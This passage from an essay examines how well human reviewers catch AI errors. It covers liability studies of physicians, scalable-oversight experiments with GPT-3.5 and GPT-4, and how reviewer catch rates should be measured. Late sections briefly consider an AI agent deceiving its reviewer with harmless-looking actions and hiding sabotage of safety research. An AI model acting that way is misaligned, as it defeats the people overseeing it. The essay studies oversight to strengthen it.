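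| Participants | Standard dose: AI for it | Standard dose: AI against it | Nonstandard dose: AI for it | Nonstandard dose: AI against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 American adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

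The same dose always got a higher rating when the AI had recommended it. The difference was statistically reliable for both doses among Americans, for the standard dose among German adults, and for the nonstandard dose among German physicians. The physicians' ratings matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so even a system without juries may not protect doctors who disagree with AI. But the differences were less than one point, and all average ratings were on the reasonable side of the scale.

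Tacconelli and colleagues see this as fairly good news, because fear of lawsuits need not stop doctors from using AI. But the same result is discouraging for error correction, because a reviewer who has good reasons to reject a wrong output also has a legal reason to accept it. In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws that shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to carry insurance and disclose performance data. The data could help a doctor explain to a jury why she ignored a flag. A shield that covered doctors only when they followed the AI would make disagreeing with it riskier by comparison.

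### Supervising systems that know more than their supervisors

A radiologist usually knows more about medicine than the software she checks. AI safety researchers worry about the opposite case, where people supervise systems that know more than they do. They call the search for reliable ways to do this scalable oversight. In one proposal, called debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. This method works only if true answers are easier to defend than false ones.

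In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested two simpler procedures on two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The participants knew that the AI was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 75% of the questions.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, then discussed them with GPT-3.5 and could change their answers. Before the discussion, half of them read arguments that the model had written for both answers. People were right 55% of the time before the discussion and 71% afterwards, but they would have scored 75% by accepting GPT-3.5's original answer every time. Those who read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance.

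The model's original answer was wrong on one question per person, or 192 in all, and people ended up with the right answer on 72 of these. That is 38%, but it overstates how well people caught the model's errors. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had given the right answer during the discussion, and another 12 were mostly slips or luck. In the other 40, people had gotten the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer from several of its replies. People also ended up wrong on about 18% of the questions that the model had answered correctly. At those rates, checking reduces errors only if the model is wrong more than about 32% of the time, and this one was wrong 25% of the time.

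When the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were right more often. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so the result needs to be replicated, but it fits the earlier finding that clinicians did better when shown evidence for and against a diagnosis. Greater suspicion of the model may explain part of the gain, because these people moved less towards its answers in general. They also estimated their own chances of being right less accurately, because they had less confidence in a model that was usually correct.

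In the second experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each over several weeks. They saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes per question searching the web. Half also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. They scored 73% with the list and 74% without it. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggestions likely to help, so a better list might have worked.

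After doing their own research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. A $15 reward for each correct answer, offered in the later part of the experiment, didn't prevent this. Recchia and colleagues attribute the effect to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Someone who confirms three true statements in an argument may become surer of its false conclusion. People's confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so their research was of some use.

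Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers and scored 73%. Two of them scored 87.5% and 89.6%, higher than anyone who had seen the AI's answers. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, but the result suggests that reviewers' time is better spent answering the questions independently. If a person who is right 73% of the time and a model that is right 75% of the time make unrelated mistakes, they will agree on about 62% of questions and be right on 89% of those. Their disagreements would show which answers need more work, and that information is lost if the person adopts the model's answers.

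Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people using a language model had outperformed both unassisted people and the model alone. On factual questions, people who exchanged more messages with the model did worse. The participants overall may have succeeded mainly by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest, a strategy that stops working once the model can correctly answer every question they can.

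### What carries over from images to agents

A radiologist can check many of an AI's claims against the X-ray itself. Experts agree about a large share of cases, and a biopsy or later scan can settle some of the others. A person checking an AI agent, which carries out tasks in many steps, often has much less evidence. If an agent compares 40 suppliers and recommends one, it may have misread a web page an hour earlier, and the final report can still look sensible. There may also be no agreed right answer if the user never said whether price mattered more than delivery time.

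The catch rates from faces and scans are therefore poor predictions for AI agents, and are probably too high where reviewers can't see the evidence. The habits behind those rates are more likely to carry over. People followed wrong suggestions in a flight simulator and in legal research as well as on mammograms, and there is no obvious reason they would stop with software. Reviewers who approve hundreds of harmless actions in a row are also likely to become less ready to object.

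Better displays may save time without solving this problem. In 2026 user studies, people checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. A new display helped them find errors faster but didn't make them meaningfully more accurate. Faster checking is still useful if it lets someone review work that would otherwise go unchecked, but it doesn't justify giving the agent more dangerous tasks.

Software has a big advantage over scans because a reviewer can run it. A test can show that a program gives the wrong total, even if nobody noticed the faulty line. But tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, and an agent that writes both the program and its tests can make the same mistake in both.

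The greatest difference between a face matcher and an advanced AI system is that the advanced system might try to deceive its reviewer, for example by choosing actions that look harmless. Many of the people who caught GPT-3.5's mistakes did so by noticing that it contradicted itself. Recchia and colleagues warn that this approach would probably fail against a model that deceives competently or is consistently wrong.

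### Is an imperfect check worth having?

A reviewer can be useful even if she misses most of the errors she sees. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, an automatic check stops 60 of them, and a reviewer catches 40% of the rest. She stops 16 errors that would otherwise have caused harm. If the errors are serious and she rarely makes correct outputs wrong, her work can easily be worth her salary. Engineers often build safe systems from unreliable parts by arranging them so that the system fails only if several parts fail at once.

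A reviewer who catches very few errors can still reveal a fault that keeps producing them. If she has a 10% chance of noticing each error, and a fault causes 20 of them, she has an 88% chance of noticing at least one, provided the chances are independent. One good report may be enough for an engineer to find the cause. The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that repeatedly tries something it shouldn't. A reviewer may also have information the model wasn't given, such as the patient's surgery last month. And she can stop the system, which is valuable even if she rarely needs to.

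Critics can accept this arithmetic and still object to relying on human review, because organisations behave differently when they believe someone is checking. Suppose a hospital would use a model without review only if it made errors on at most 1% of scans. Because radiologists will check the output, it accepts a cheaper model with an error rate of 3%. The radiologists would have to catch two thirds of the errors to get back to 1%, without adding any of their own. If they catch 40%, patients are worse off than with the better model and no reviewer. The European Parliament raised a related concern in an opinion that Laux and Ruschemeier quote, warning that keeping a person in the loop can lead to a system operating with more autonomy than its designers intended.

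Nominal review also shifts blame onto the reviewer. Bettelheim cites researchers at Johns Hopkins who found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, the health systems that bought the technology, or regulators. The researchers argue that responsibility "unduly shifts to the human operator", who appears to be in control. A radiologist with 30 seconds per mammogram and a legal incentive to agree with the AI has little control in practice. But because she signs the report, the people who chose the software and set the pace have less reason to fix either.

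These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because one applies when an organisation knows how good its reviewers are and the other applies when it doesn't. The objection to nominal review is convincing as a rule for planning. A deployer that has not measured its reviewers' catch rate should choose a model it would be willing to use without them. It can still keep the reviewers, who will probably catch some errors, but it shouldn't accept a worse model or fewer safeguards because of them.

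### What a deployer would have to measure

To justify relying on reviewers, a deployer would need to know:

- how often the model is wrong on the deployer's own cases, with false positives and false negatives counted separately
- how many of those errors the reviewers catch in their normal work, which seeded errors can estimate
- how many correct outputs they reject, and how often their corrections are right
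- how many errors they catch among those that the other safeguards miss
- how much time they have, and what happens to them when they disagree with the AI

With these numbers, the deployer can work out whether review is above the break-even point and how much harm remains. It is easy to overlook that two safeguards may catch the same errors. A reviewer might catch 60% of all errors but only 20% of those that get past an automatic check, because the check has already caught most of the errors she would notice. If the model makes 100 errors and the check stops 60, she would stop eight of the remaining 40, rather than the 24 expected from her overall catch rate.

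The deployer would have to repeat the measurements after major updates to the model and whenever the reviewers' workload changes. A regulator could ask for the results. This requirement would be easier to enforce than a duty to make people aware of automation bias, because an inspector can check a catch rate.

Some safety plans require a level of reliability that is hard to demonstrate. To show with 95% confidence that reviewers miss fewer than 1% of a certain kind of error, a deployer would have to plant about 300 examples and have the reviewers catch every one. A face recognition company can collect 300 false matches in an afternoon. An AI company that worries about an agent sabotaging its safety research has few real examples to copy, and the ones it invents may be easier to spot than those a capable agent would choose. It could pay a skilled team to hide sabotage as well as they can and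 test its reviewers on that, but the measured catch rate would apply only to agents that hide sabotage no better than the team does.
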